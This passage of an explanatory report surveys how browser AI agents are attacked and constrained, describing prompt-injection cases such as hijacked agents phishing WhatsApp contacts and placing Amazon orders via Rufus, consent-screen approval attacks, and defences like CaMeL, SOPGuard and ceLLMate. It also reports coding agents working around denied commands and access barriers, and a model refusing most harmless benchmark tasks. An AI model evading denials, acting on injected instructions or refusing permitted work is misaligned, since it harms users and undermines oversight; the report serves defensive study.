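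Willison quickly checked only two sites, and part of what he saw may not have been a failure. Switching to another application does not necessarily count as leaving the browser tab, which may still be active in its window. GitHub might also not have been on OpenAI's list of sensitive sites. But OpenAI gives a bank as an example of a sensitive context, and Willison's account suggests that he saw no alert on the bank's site either.

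Willison had added no correction to his post by August 2026, the month OpenAI closed Atlas. He compared watch mode to driver-assistance systems that require people to keep their hands on the wheel, and wrote that he wanted to see it working before he counted it as a meaningful safeguard. Watch mode also shares a weakness with those systems, because a user can keep the right tab open while reading a phone, just as a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road.

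### Claude's permission modes

Anthropic lets users of Claude in Chrome choose how often they want to approve things:

| Mode | Earlier name | Who reviews each action | When Claude asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | The user | Before each action, or once for a plan and again for sensitive actions |
| Automatically approve | None | An automated safety check | When the check blocks an action and Claude needs the user's help |
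| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | Nobody | Never, according to the description of the mode |

Manual approval works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the older one, Claude proposes a plan that lists the websites it wants to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it on its own, but asks before visiting other sites or taking sensitive actions, such as downloading a file. The newer panel runs on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. There, Claude asks before each action instead of proposing a plan, although the user can allow all actions on a website with one click.

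Claude can write the plan before reading the pages it will visit, so a hostile page it reaches later cannot influence the list of approved sites. But the user approves the plan without having seen the individual actions.

Automatic approval is the default in the newer panel. A safety check reviews each action for signs of prompt injection, data theft or similar problems. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking at every step. Anthropic writes that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past this check, but it gives no error rates in its guide. For work involving money, messages or important files, Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider manual approval.

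The guide's description of skip mode conflicts with another part of the guide. Anthropic writes that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in this mode, but also lists actions that need explicit permission regardless of mode, including permanent deletions and changes to permission settings. If Claude does ask before emptying the trash in skip mode, the question probably comes from the model itself, as it seems to have in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test.

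ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* reports that Zenity Labs researchers considered "Ask before acting" largely a policy-based safeguard and warned that Claude might go beyond what the user meant to approve.

The name of a setting can also be misleading. In Claude's ordinary chatbot, users can mark a connected tool as "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner chose this option and found that Claude still created an email draft without asking. A record in the browser showed that the product had marked the action as not requiring approval. An unsent draft does little harm, but people who choose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a prompt. Michael and Roesner found no way to prevent this except by removing Claude's access to the tool.

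### When a coding agent ignores a denial

An approval rule also has to cover what happens after a request is denied. OpenAI documented one way this can go wrong in tests of Codex, its coding agent.

Codex has an optional feature called Auto-review, in which a second model reviews commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it works. If the reviewer considers a command unsafe, Codex blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Codex enforces the block whether or not the agent cooperates, but it relies on the agent to follow the instruction about similar attempts.

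OpenAI began each test just after a command had been denied. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5 percent of runs, nearly always with a similar command. In 0.3 percent of runs, it exploited gaps in a poorly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra did neither. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, so the rates don't show how often this behavior occurs in practice.

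In a companion test, the agents encountered other barriers, such as access-denied errors. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes.

Neither test involved an attacker. The agents were too persistent in pursuing their tasks. Claude's automatic mode could have the same problem, because Claude is supposed to look for a safer route after an action is blocked. This is useful if the new route is safer, but the safety check has to detect the same harmful action if Claude proposes it in another form.

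### Requests the user did not make

A permission system can also fail by treating somebody else's request as the user's. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security firm Manifold had found this flaw in Claude's Chrome extension. Another browser extension with access to claude.ai could start any of nine built-in tasks as though the user had requested it. Three of these tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

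The flaw's severity depended largely on the permission mode. In "Ask before acting" mode, the user had to click an approval box before Claude could read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without a prompt, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6. An approval box is a fairly good safeguard here, because a user who hasn't asked Claude for anything has an obvious reason to be suspicious when one appears.

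Manifold also found that the extension could open its side panel directly in the mode without approvals. A warning appeared only after the session had started. Outsiders had no direct way to trigger this, though Manifold pointed out that a future bug could give them one.

Manifold reported both problems on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It considered the forged requests part of ClaudeBleed, a flaw LayerX had found earlier, and wrote that the report on that flaw "remains open pending a complete fix". It did not consider the side panel's behaviour a vulnerability because the extension opened that way only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

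Anthropic had responded to ClaudeBleed by limiting outside requests to the nine tasks, so another extension could no longer give Claude arbitrary instructions. But The Hacker News inspected the version released on July 7 and found that both problems remained. Anthropic had published neither a fix nor a response to the findings by July 14.

The extension accepted the request before any model had to evaluate it, so the flaw did not depend on which Claude model the user had selected, and better refusal training would not have fixed it.

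*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described Manifold's work as one of four demonstrations against AI agents within about ten days. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate not only Claude in Chrome but also the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon. These attacks require getting a malicious extension into the user's browser, which is harder than posting a comment on a public web page.

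### Agents that click "approve"

Websites have their own confirmation prompts. For instance, when an outside app requests access to someone's account, the service shows a consent screen and waits for the account holder to approve. A browser agent working in the user's logged-in session can also click the approval button.

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested how easily a web page could lead an agent to click "Approve". He built agents with the open-source tool Browser Use, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and ran them on websites he had set up. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but the page presented approving an outside app as part of the task. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied a webhook, an address to which a service automatically sends information about an account.

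The user never mentioned the app or the address. Yet without a defence, the agents approved the app in all 53 attack runs of the first scenario and registered the address in all 20 of the second. When the page contained harmless text instead, they did neither in any of 92 runs. This is strong evidence that the misleading text caused the behaviour.

Warnings on the consent screen did not stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from approving the request. The screen labelled the requested access with a code containing the word "privileged", but the model approved it every time, including on a version that asked the reader to review the details first.

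Hossen then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an explicit instruction that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, one of ten attacks succeeded on another version of the pages, which gave clearer clues about who was who. Both samples are small, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 35 to 93 percent and 0.3 to 45 percent. A vendor that tested only the clearer pages could easily have thought the instruction worked well.

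His proposed solution is a check on the server that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, which Hossen calls the authority envelope. For an app, an entry names the app, the account and the scope of access. For a webhook, it is the full address. If *E* is the set of authorised entries and *r* is the agent's request, the rule is

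accept *r* only if *r* ∈ *E*

A request to summarise a page authorises no access, so the list *E* is empty and the service rejects every approval. Nothing the agent reads later can add to *E*.

With this check in place, the agents still tried to carry out the unauthorised action in all 70 attack runs. Some tried more than once, and the service rejected all 103 requests. In all 73 control runs where the user's task named the action, the action went through.

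The list has to be specific. In another test, the user authorised access to one account but the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all five runs, and the service blocked the approval each time. A list that named only the app would have let these requests through. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight of its runs and did not submit the approval.

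The experiment shows that the check works when the list is correct, but producing that list may be the harder problem. Hossen's software only had to interpret two fixed forms of request. Real users phrase requests in many ways, some too vague to authorise any specific action. Someone who asks an agent to "finish the setup" would have to name the webhook address before the service would accept it. The service also needs a signal that an agent is using the session, and it must receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter.

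The agents in the 73 out of 73 result had no confirmation policy or other vendor safeguards, and each scenario used only one misleading note, so the result is not a failure rate for commercial browsers. On the clearer pages, GPT-5.4 approved the app in four of ten runs.

In 49 of the 53 runs where the service blocked an app, the agent's final answer still listed approving the access as a next step. A user who trusted that answer might then approve the app themselves, and the check would not stop them, because it applies only to the agent.

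### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts may stop reading them. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on "privacy fatigue", which found that overwhelmed users become more likely to ignore warnings or grant more access than they should. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often gave users a poor choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they had little control over.

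Even attentive users make many mistakes. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data, and in a quarter of these the assistant asked for some data the task did not require. The researchers encouraged caution by asking about privacy beforehand and warning with each question that the assistant might request unnecessary data.

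Ninety-seven percent of participants shared more data than they needed to at least once. They agreed to share unnecessary data about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and about 38 percent of the time when they recognised that it was not. Task reframing can therefore work on the person who answers a prompt as well as on the agent, because people are much more likely to approve a request that seems to be part of the task.

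Participants were more careful with sensitive information. They withheld Social Security numbers about 46 percent of the time even when the task required those numbers. They were less willing to let the assistant automatically share financial data than entertainment data. The study used hypothetical scenarios and took about 18 minutes, so it measures judgement better than it measures the fatigue that builds up over weeks of real prompts.

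Wu and colleagues propose using a model that predicts each user's decisions so that users see fewer prompts. The model was right 85 percent of the time overall and 94 percent for its high-confidence predictions. Its accuracy was 67 percent with no record of a user's past decisions, and adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised that by about 11 percentage points.

Such a model could save users a lot of effort, but it learns what people tend to allow, which is not always what is safe. The paper also notes that most of its analysis covers only requests for data the tasks needed. The 85 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about how the model would handle a dishonest request.

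Users could instead write standing rules, such as "never share my passport number". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares such rules with prompts at the moment of action, using a simulated agent that goes beyond the user's request. The experiment measures how much overreach each approach blocks and how much of the user's time it takes. The paper points out that a rule requiring the agent to ask first still leaves the user to decide each case.

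A general rule based on one decision could be wrong for a later case. The same paper cites this problem in Janus, a system for testing permission assistants. UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* describes Janus as a test of six assistant designs. Rules also need to be easy to change, but Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let users revise or revoke permissions.

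OpenAI's confirmation recall figures measure whether the agent asks, not how the user answers. If the prompt is the only safeguard left, the chance that it stops a harmful action is

P(stopped) = P(agent asks) × P(user declines, given the prompt)

If users decline half of the harmful actions they are asked about, raising confirmation recall from 92 to 100 percent would increase the share of harmful actions stopped only from 46 to 50 percent. Vendors might achieve more by removing unnecessary prompts so that users pay attention to the rest. Confirmation recall doesn't account for unnecessary prompts, because an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent.

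## Limits enforced in code

A confirmation prompt does little to protect a user who has stopped reading prompts. A hard-coded gate uses ordinary software to block the action, so it doesn't depend on the user's attention or on the agent asking for confirmation.

### What makes a gate independent of the model

A gate is independent of the model if its check runs in software outside the model and relies only on facts that text on a page can't change, such as the page's address. A gate that relies on whether an order is "only a test" isn't independent, because the agent learns that from the page.

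An attacker can get past a check even if it runs outside the agent's model. For example, if software blocks an action whenever a classifier's score passes a threshold, an attacker can lower the score by rewording the page.

Browsers already enforce many limits in code. As Iqbal (2026) points out in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, a link can open a page and a form can send its fields, but a plain heading can do neither, whatever its text. An agent that receives the page as a screenshot or plain text loses these distinctions, so the text of a heading may lead it to press a button elsewhere on the page.

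The right place for the check is also hard to find. A browser agent mostly clicks and types, and a click at a given point may open a message on one page and delete it on another. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *ceLLMate* that an agent barred from going directly to a website could still get there by another route. The check therefore has to sit at a point that every route passes through, such as the request the browser sends to the website's server.

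### Gates in current products

The simplest limit to enforce in code is a list of blocked sites. OpenAI, for example, stopped ChatGPT agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities. But someone has to add each site or category to the list, so a new fake shop probably won't be on it. Lists also don't stop hostile content on sites people need. Brave demonstrated a prompt injection on Comet using a Reddit comment, and few vendors would block Reddit.

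If an agent lacks a capability, developers don't need a list to restrict how it uses that capability. According to Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, Atlas could not reach the user's files or localhost, the address for services running on the user's own computer. Trail of Bits suggests also removing the user's logins by running the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies or history. The agent then couldn't misuse the user's accounts if it were hijacked, but it also couldn't do useful work in them unless the user logged in again.

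Vendors can also restrict network requests. OpenAI limited what ChatGPT agent's terminal could fetch and allowed it to make only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages and files. This rules out the usual ways of uploading a file, but a GET request can still leak data because the address it sends to the receiving server can contain that data. The limit on what the terminal could fetch therefore probably mattered more than the restriction to GET.

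Parker says that Chrome uses a fixed check to restrict addresses written by a model to known, public ones, because they could otherwise contain private data.

These gates cover only one way ChatGPT agent could send data out. It also had a visual browser that could fill in forms on ordinary websites. For the browser, OpenAI relied mainly on training, monitors, confirmations and watch mode.

### The purchase button in Atlas

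In January 2026, Zenity Labs reported two attacks on Atlas to OpenAI. Both began with an ordinary user request and content the researchers had planted in a public thread on X.

In one case, Atlas sent phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. Several limits failed: a classifier that screened the page, a prompt injection classifier, a check on sensitive sites, and an instruction to ask before sending messages. All of them depended on a judgement about what the page or the user meant. The sensitive-site check was also a classifier, though it first looked like a hard block because Atlas stopped without explanation.

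In the other attack, Atlas filled a cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it always stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers tried for a couple of days to get past this limit, failed, and concluded that it was in Atlas's code. They inferred this from the agent's behaviour, and they had already misinterpreted one stop. But this limit held for days after the others had failed, so it probably didn't depend on the model's judgement.

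The order went through anyway. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which can place an order from the customer's cart. Atlas asked it to, and Rufus complied as if the customer had asked. (Rufus then described the order as an Xbox, although it was for a tablet.)

OpenAI had restricted one button, but the user cares whether an order is placed. If several controls can place an order, all of them need restrictions to limit that outcome. OpenAI could not change Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and it would have had to anticipate every shopping assistant that could take an order.

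Amazon was in a better position to stop the purchase, because every order reaches its servers. It could require the customer to approve any order that an agent starts, much as Hossen's server-side check rejects access that the user's task did not authorise. A spending limit on the payment token would also apply whichever control the agent used to place the order. Nothing stopped Atlas from changing the delivery address, so a check on that step might have kept the goods from the attacker even after the purchase.

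OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17, described "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and said it was still working on resistance to such attacks. Zenity Labs wrote that there was no patch and argued that none was possible, because an agent's whole job is to read content and act on it. That is a reasonable defence of OpenAI on prompt injection in general, but it is less convincing for the purchase, where OpenAI could have added further gates, such as one on address changes.

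Atlas has since closed, and OpenAI's page on its later cloud browser doesn't make clear whether the one limit that held is still in use.

### Google's Agent Origin Sets

Restricting which sites a task can access can rule out many harmful actions at once. For example, an agent that can't open WhatsApp can't send messages there through any button or assistant.

Google's version for Chrome is called Agent Origin Sets. As Parker describes the design, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read content from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, it may also click and type. If *R* is the read-only set and *W* is the read-writable set, data may move from origin *a* to origin *b* only if

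*a* ∈ *R* ∪ *W* and *b* ∈ *W*

For someone buying a T-shirt, a review site might be in *R* and the shop in *W*. The user's webmail would be in neither, so even a hijacked agent could not read it. Chrome can enforce part of this by never sending the model content from outside the two sets, such as an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated site.

The planning model proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides whether each is relevant to the task. A variant of the User Alignment Critic makes this decision when the planning model tries to open a new site, and it also checks the destination when a page sends the browser to a new origin on its own. The planning model can use pages the user has explicitly shared, but it can't add an origin without approval.

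Software enforces the sets, but something first has to judge which sites belong in them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Google's partial answer is that the gating function never sees untrusted web content. But the planning model, which makes the proposals, does see it. If a user asks only for a T-shirt, a proposal to open WhatsApp should look wrong. If the user asks the agent to "sort out Saturday's party", the same proposal looks reasonable, whether it came from the user's needs or from a hostile page.

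Google also launched with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. This may be why Gemini could read frames from other sites in the University of Washington tests, although Chrome might not apply the sets at all when a user just asks about a page.

Iqbal notes that hiding unrelated frames also fails to remove content that third parties, such as advertisers, often use scripts to write directly into the main page. The browser gives this content the site's own origin. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the site itself.

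Iqbal's alternative, INTACT, records which script created or changed each element. It gives the model one element at a time, so text in an advertisement can't influence what the agent does with the checkout button. The software then allows only actions that the element supports and requires the user's consent before acting on third-party content. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8 percent of attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1 percent for a conventional one. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. But INTACT relies on the site itself being honest, so it would not protect anyone from a fake shop.

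### Restoring the barrier between sites

Trail of Bits published a threat model in January 2026 that helps explain why origins matter so much. It divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation and local state, the servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. Trouble starts when data crosses between zones without adequate control, which can happen in four ways:

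| Violation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Injection | Untrusted content enters the conversation |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the conversation |
| Reverse context in | The agent uses something in the conversation to change the user's state on a website, for instance by logging in |
| Context out | Data from the conversation leaves in a request |

Injection alone can make an agent give a false answer. Combined with context out, it can leak the conversation to the attacker, including any private data that has come in from a website. Trail of Bits demonstrated such combinations on several products, which it did not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

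Its version of the same-origin policy for agents counts the origins in the conversation. If there are none, the agent may send requests anywhere. If there is one, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If there are two or more, it may not send any requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model. Ordinary software could enforce this rule without understanding any page. But an agent comparing laptops at two shops couldn't send any more requests once it had read pages from both.

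Wang and colleagues measured how much agents need such a barrier. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has 10 categories of pages with private data, such as banking and pharmacy accounts, and 5 categories of pages where data could leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, an agent first does a task involving private data on one site, then a harmless task on another site, where the page contains an injection meant to obtain the data. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted data into the second page, so partial leaks did not count.

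The researchers ran the two commercial browsers by hand, three times for each of the 50 combinations of categories. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66 percent, and Comet leaked it in 61 to 67 percent, depending on the model (both rates are calculated from the published results). Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, where the attacker can control the whole form, but in only 12 of 30 on GitHub.

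Without an injection, the agent leaked no data when it visited the two sites in turn. But when it summarised a page containing a frame from another site, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the frame's data across in every run.

Wang and colleagues then added a defence, SOPGuard, to BrowserOS. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and text that the agent derives from several sources receives all their labels. Before the agent writes text *x* into a page with origin *k*, the software compares *k* with *O*, the set of labels on *x*. It interrupts and asks the user if

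∃ *o* ∈ *O* such that *o* ≠ *k*

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to zero on the benchmark. It had no statistically detectable effect on how much useful work the agent completed, but tasks took 2 to 6 percent longer.

Ordinary code compares the labels, but the agent works out which sources a new piece of text came from. If it leaves out a label, the check may miss a leak. With data from up to 10 origins, the average overlap between the stronger models' labels and the correct ones was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. Attacks aimed at the labelling step raised the violation rate only slightly, though the researchers accept that better attacks may be possible. Software could assign the labels instead, by giving every new text the labels of all the pages read so far, but the user would then see many needless warnings.

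The zero rate also depends partly on how Wang and colleagues define a violation, since they don't count transfers the user approves. If a tired user approved everything, the data would leak and the measured rate would still be zero.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy is not sufficient, because an agent can leak private data within a single site, for instance by posting account details in a public comment. They argue that it is also unnecessary, because many useful tasks move data between sites with the user's approval.

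In a test by Zverev and colleagues, 53 to 73 percent of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This is consistent with the zero success rate on SOPBench, because their test included attacks within a single site and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted content.

Their alternative, SPIDES, tracks information by page element instead of by site. Website operators label which elements are trustworthy and who may see them. SPIDES hides untrusted or confidential text from the agent behind placeholders, then checks each action against the labels and asks the user before allowing any that would break the rules. It blocked every attack in the test and completed 67 to 86 percent of ordinary tasks. Its guarantee assumes that users have accounts only on sites whose operators they trust, and that those operators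 label their pages correctly.

### CaMeL

An agent's plan is safe from a hostile page if the plan is complete before the agent reads the page. This is the idea behind CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. If a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague, it works like this:

1. A privileged model reads the request, but not the notes, and writes a short program with the steps to follow.
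2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before each use of a tool. For instance, a rule might allow private data to go only to people with permission to read it.

An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it can't add a second recipient, because the model that chose the steps was never given it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that the security rules constrain the agent's actions, so they can block some unsafe ones even if the plan has been corrupted.

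*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in multi-agent systems. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent used it. For GPT-4.1, the most vulnerable model, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the benchmark's fixed attacks may just have been too weak for it.

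CaMeL also reduced the agents' success rate on a separate set of 112 professional tasks, by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 13.4 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output.

All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. An agent would correctly treat some text as untrusted data, then include it in a message to a second agent, which took the whole message as instructions from its user. The researchers eliminated these attacks by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

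Rufus similarly treated a hijacked agent's request as the customer's. Separate channels would be harder to introduce there because Atlas and Rufus belonged to different companies, and both would have had to use the same protocol.

CaMeL is also harder to apply to browsing, because a click, unlike a call to an email tool, can do almost anything, and the agent often has to see a page before it knows where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version in which the privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for different situations, and a quarantined model reports what is on the screen. Meng and colleagues object that a manipulated page can still steer such an agent into a branch that is valid but not what the user wanted.

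In CaMeL, the model writes its plans in Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that some features of Python make it difficult to guarantee how information will flow, and recommends a more restrictive language.

### ceLLMate

ceLLMate, by Meng and colleagues, restricts the requests an agent's browser may send but not the agent's plan. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that lists what each type of request does, such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow, forbid or limit these actions.

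Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker from Amazon for no more than $50. A language model chooses the policies for the task, using only the user's request and the policy descriptions, and the user confirms the choice. The software then checks every request the agent makes and can refuse an order above $50. It can also count orders, so that the agent doesn't get around the limit by placing two for $49 each.

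The researchers tested ceLLMate with scripts that carried out 12 attacks on the software development site GitLab, as though an attacker had complete control of the agent. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Each attack needed an action that the policy forbade, so the test shows that the gate works but not what share of all attacks it would stop. If a policy allows the agent to post comments, ceLLMate doesn't check their content.

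Pages took 7 to 15 percent longer to load, which is minor compared with the time agents spend waiting for a model. The choice of policies is a weaker point, although three models chose exactly the right ones for 94 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and type of website. If a model chooses too many policies and the user doesn't notice, the software enforces a limit that is too loose.

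ceLLMate could in principle have stopped the Rufus purchase, but only if Amazon's sitemap had identified an order through Rufus as a purchase. Where a sitemap is incomplete, users have no more protection than they do now. The prototype also doesn't check WebSockets, a type of continuous connection that many sites use for live updates.

### When gates block legitimate tasks

The main objection to strict gates is that they can't distinguish data theft from legitimate tasks. Zverev and colleagues wrote 56 ordinary tasks for their benchmark, and 22 of them required moving data between sites. Trail of Bits' rule would block many of those 22. ceLLMate would refuse an ordinary request like "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a shop.

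One alternative is for the gate to prompt the user for approval instead of blocking the action. SOPGuard does this because users often do want to send information from one site to another. But prompting brings back approval fatigue, so the number of prompts matters. Zverev and colleagues extended SOPGuard and another defence to give the same guarantees as SPIDES by requiring more approvals. With a maximum of eight approvals, agents using SPIDES completed more tasks than agents using either extended defence, with every model tested.

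Gates can also become more precise. A spending limit interferes with fewer purchases than a ban, and a label on one paragraph interferes less than a label on a whole site. This precision usually requires help from websites. Meng and colleagues expect developers to provide it, because developers already maintain similar files for search engines and browser security. But Meng and colleagues also note that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt encrypted connections, which suggests that adoption of agent sitemaps could also be slow. Iqbal is more sceptical, since sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures, and therefore designed INTACT to work without their cooperation. INTACT disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks.

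Limits that depend on a model's judgement also block legitimate work. With no attack present, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in one benchmark by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They think the test environment probably looked suspicious to the model, so the rate may be much lower in normal use.

The objection is weakest for actions that are rare, high-stakes and quick for a person to do. Atlas kept its agent from clicking the purchase button, but the agent could still find the product and fill the cart, so an honest customer only had to make the last click. A ban on moving data between sites would interfere with far more of what people want from a browser agent, so vendors have a better case for approvals or finer rules there.

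## How often the limits fail

Limits that depend on a model's judgement fail more easily than the limit on Atlas's purchase button. Vendors and researchers measure how easily they fail using the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

### How testers arrive at a rate

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser environments it had built, using attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The attacker made ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. With extended thinking turned on, Opus 5 did what the attacker wanted in 3.7 percent of attempts.

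When Anthropic tested the model alone in the same test, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments, or 8.5 percent. No attempt succeeded with auto mode, which adds probes that flag malicious content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

The rate also depends on which pages are tested. Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack. Including pages where the agent never reached the hostile text would have lowered the rate without making the agent any safer.

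A model can also do well on a fixed set of known attacks and still fail against new ones. Anthropic therefore uses adaptive attackers, who refine their attacks after seeing how the target responds. But the system an attacker practises on can differ from the one it is tested against. In Anthropic's coding test, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan practised on older models before Anthropic used it on newer ones. In the browser test, Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers practised against auto mode or only against the model. The zero would be stronger evidence if they had practised against auto mode.

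Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests give attackers other advantages. Real attackers usually don't know the product's details, and they risk detection if they keep trying.

### Anthropic's figures for browser use

Anthropic has published browser results since its August 2025 pilot. It later reported results for Opus 4.5 against an attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's results. The last four rows come from the Opus 5 system card and show results with extended thinking.

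| Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | Adaptive attacker, share of attacks the model encountered | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 1 success in 148 | 0.68% | Not given here |
| Opus 4.8 | 129 environments, share of attempts | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | Same | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | Same | 0.93% | 0% |
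| Opus 5 | Same | 3.7% | 0% |

Anthropic kept changing the test, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. Only the last four rows are directly comparable. Opus 4.8's rate without safeguards is almost four times Opus 4.5's, which could reflect harder attacks, a less resistant model or both.

Anthropic's safeguards have improved, though. The older ones lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while the newer ones lowered it to 1.4 percent. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, a rate of about 1 percent is still a meaningful risk.

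Press reports on Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates of 31.5 percent without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Anthropic later confirmed that 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded without safeguards. The attacker succeeded at least once in 81 of those 129 environments, or 63 percent. With auto mode, Anthropic reported one success in 1,290 attempts, or 0.08 percent. The 0.5 percent in the press reports may refer to an earlier set of safeguards. Opus 4.8 also scored 0.5 percent for single attempts on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

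Neither column gives the rate for a user who turns auto mode off. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic tested, always runs the probes, but Anthropic left them out of the "without safeguards" figures to measure the model alone. The rate with only the probes running is probably between the two columns' figures.

Extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's rate in the browser test from 17.8 to 31.5 percent but lowered it in the coding test from 17.4 to 7.0 percent. A vendor can't assume a setting that helps in one product will help in another.

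The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the result with auto mode, where no attack succeeded in 129 environments. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.8 percent, even if the environments are a fair sample of the attacks users will meet. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a machine-written digest, describes an attack on a coding agent that reportedly beat auto mode 80 percent of the time. This is a reason not to extend the browser result to other products.

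Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5.

However, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that such text is hard to defend against because it arrives inside the user's message, without the label that marks the contents of a web page. Digital Matters found no figure for the size of the regression. A test that puts attacks only in web pages would miss the regression, but someone who copies a suspicious email into an agent's side panel could be exposed to it.

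### What other vendors publish

OpenAI reported its 2025 results for ChatGPT agent as the percentage of attacks the model resisted, so the attack success rate is 100 minus that figure.

| Test | ChatGPT agent resisted | Operator (o3) resisted | ChatGPT agent's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | Not given | 0.5% |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 5% |
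| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 22% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 67% | 75% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at resisting both kinds of data theft. The attacks in the text browser were synthetic, while those in the visual browser came from scenarios that red-teamers had identified. OpenAI notes that these results cover only the model's behaviour, not the product's other defences, such as monitors and confirmation prompts.

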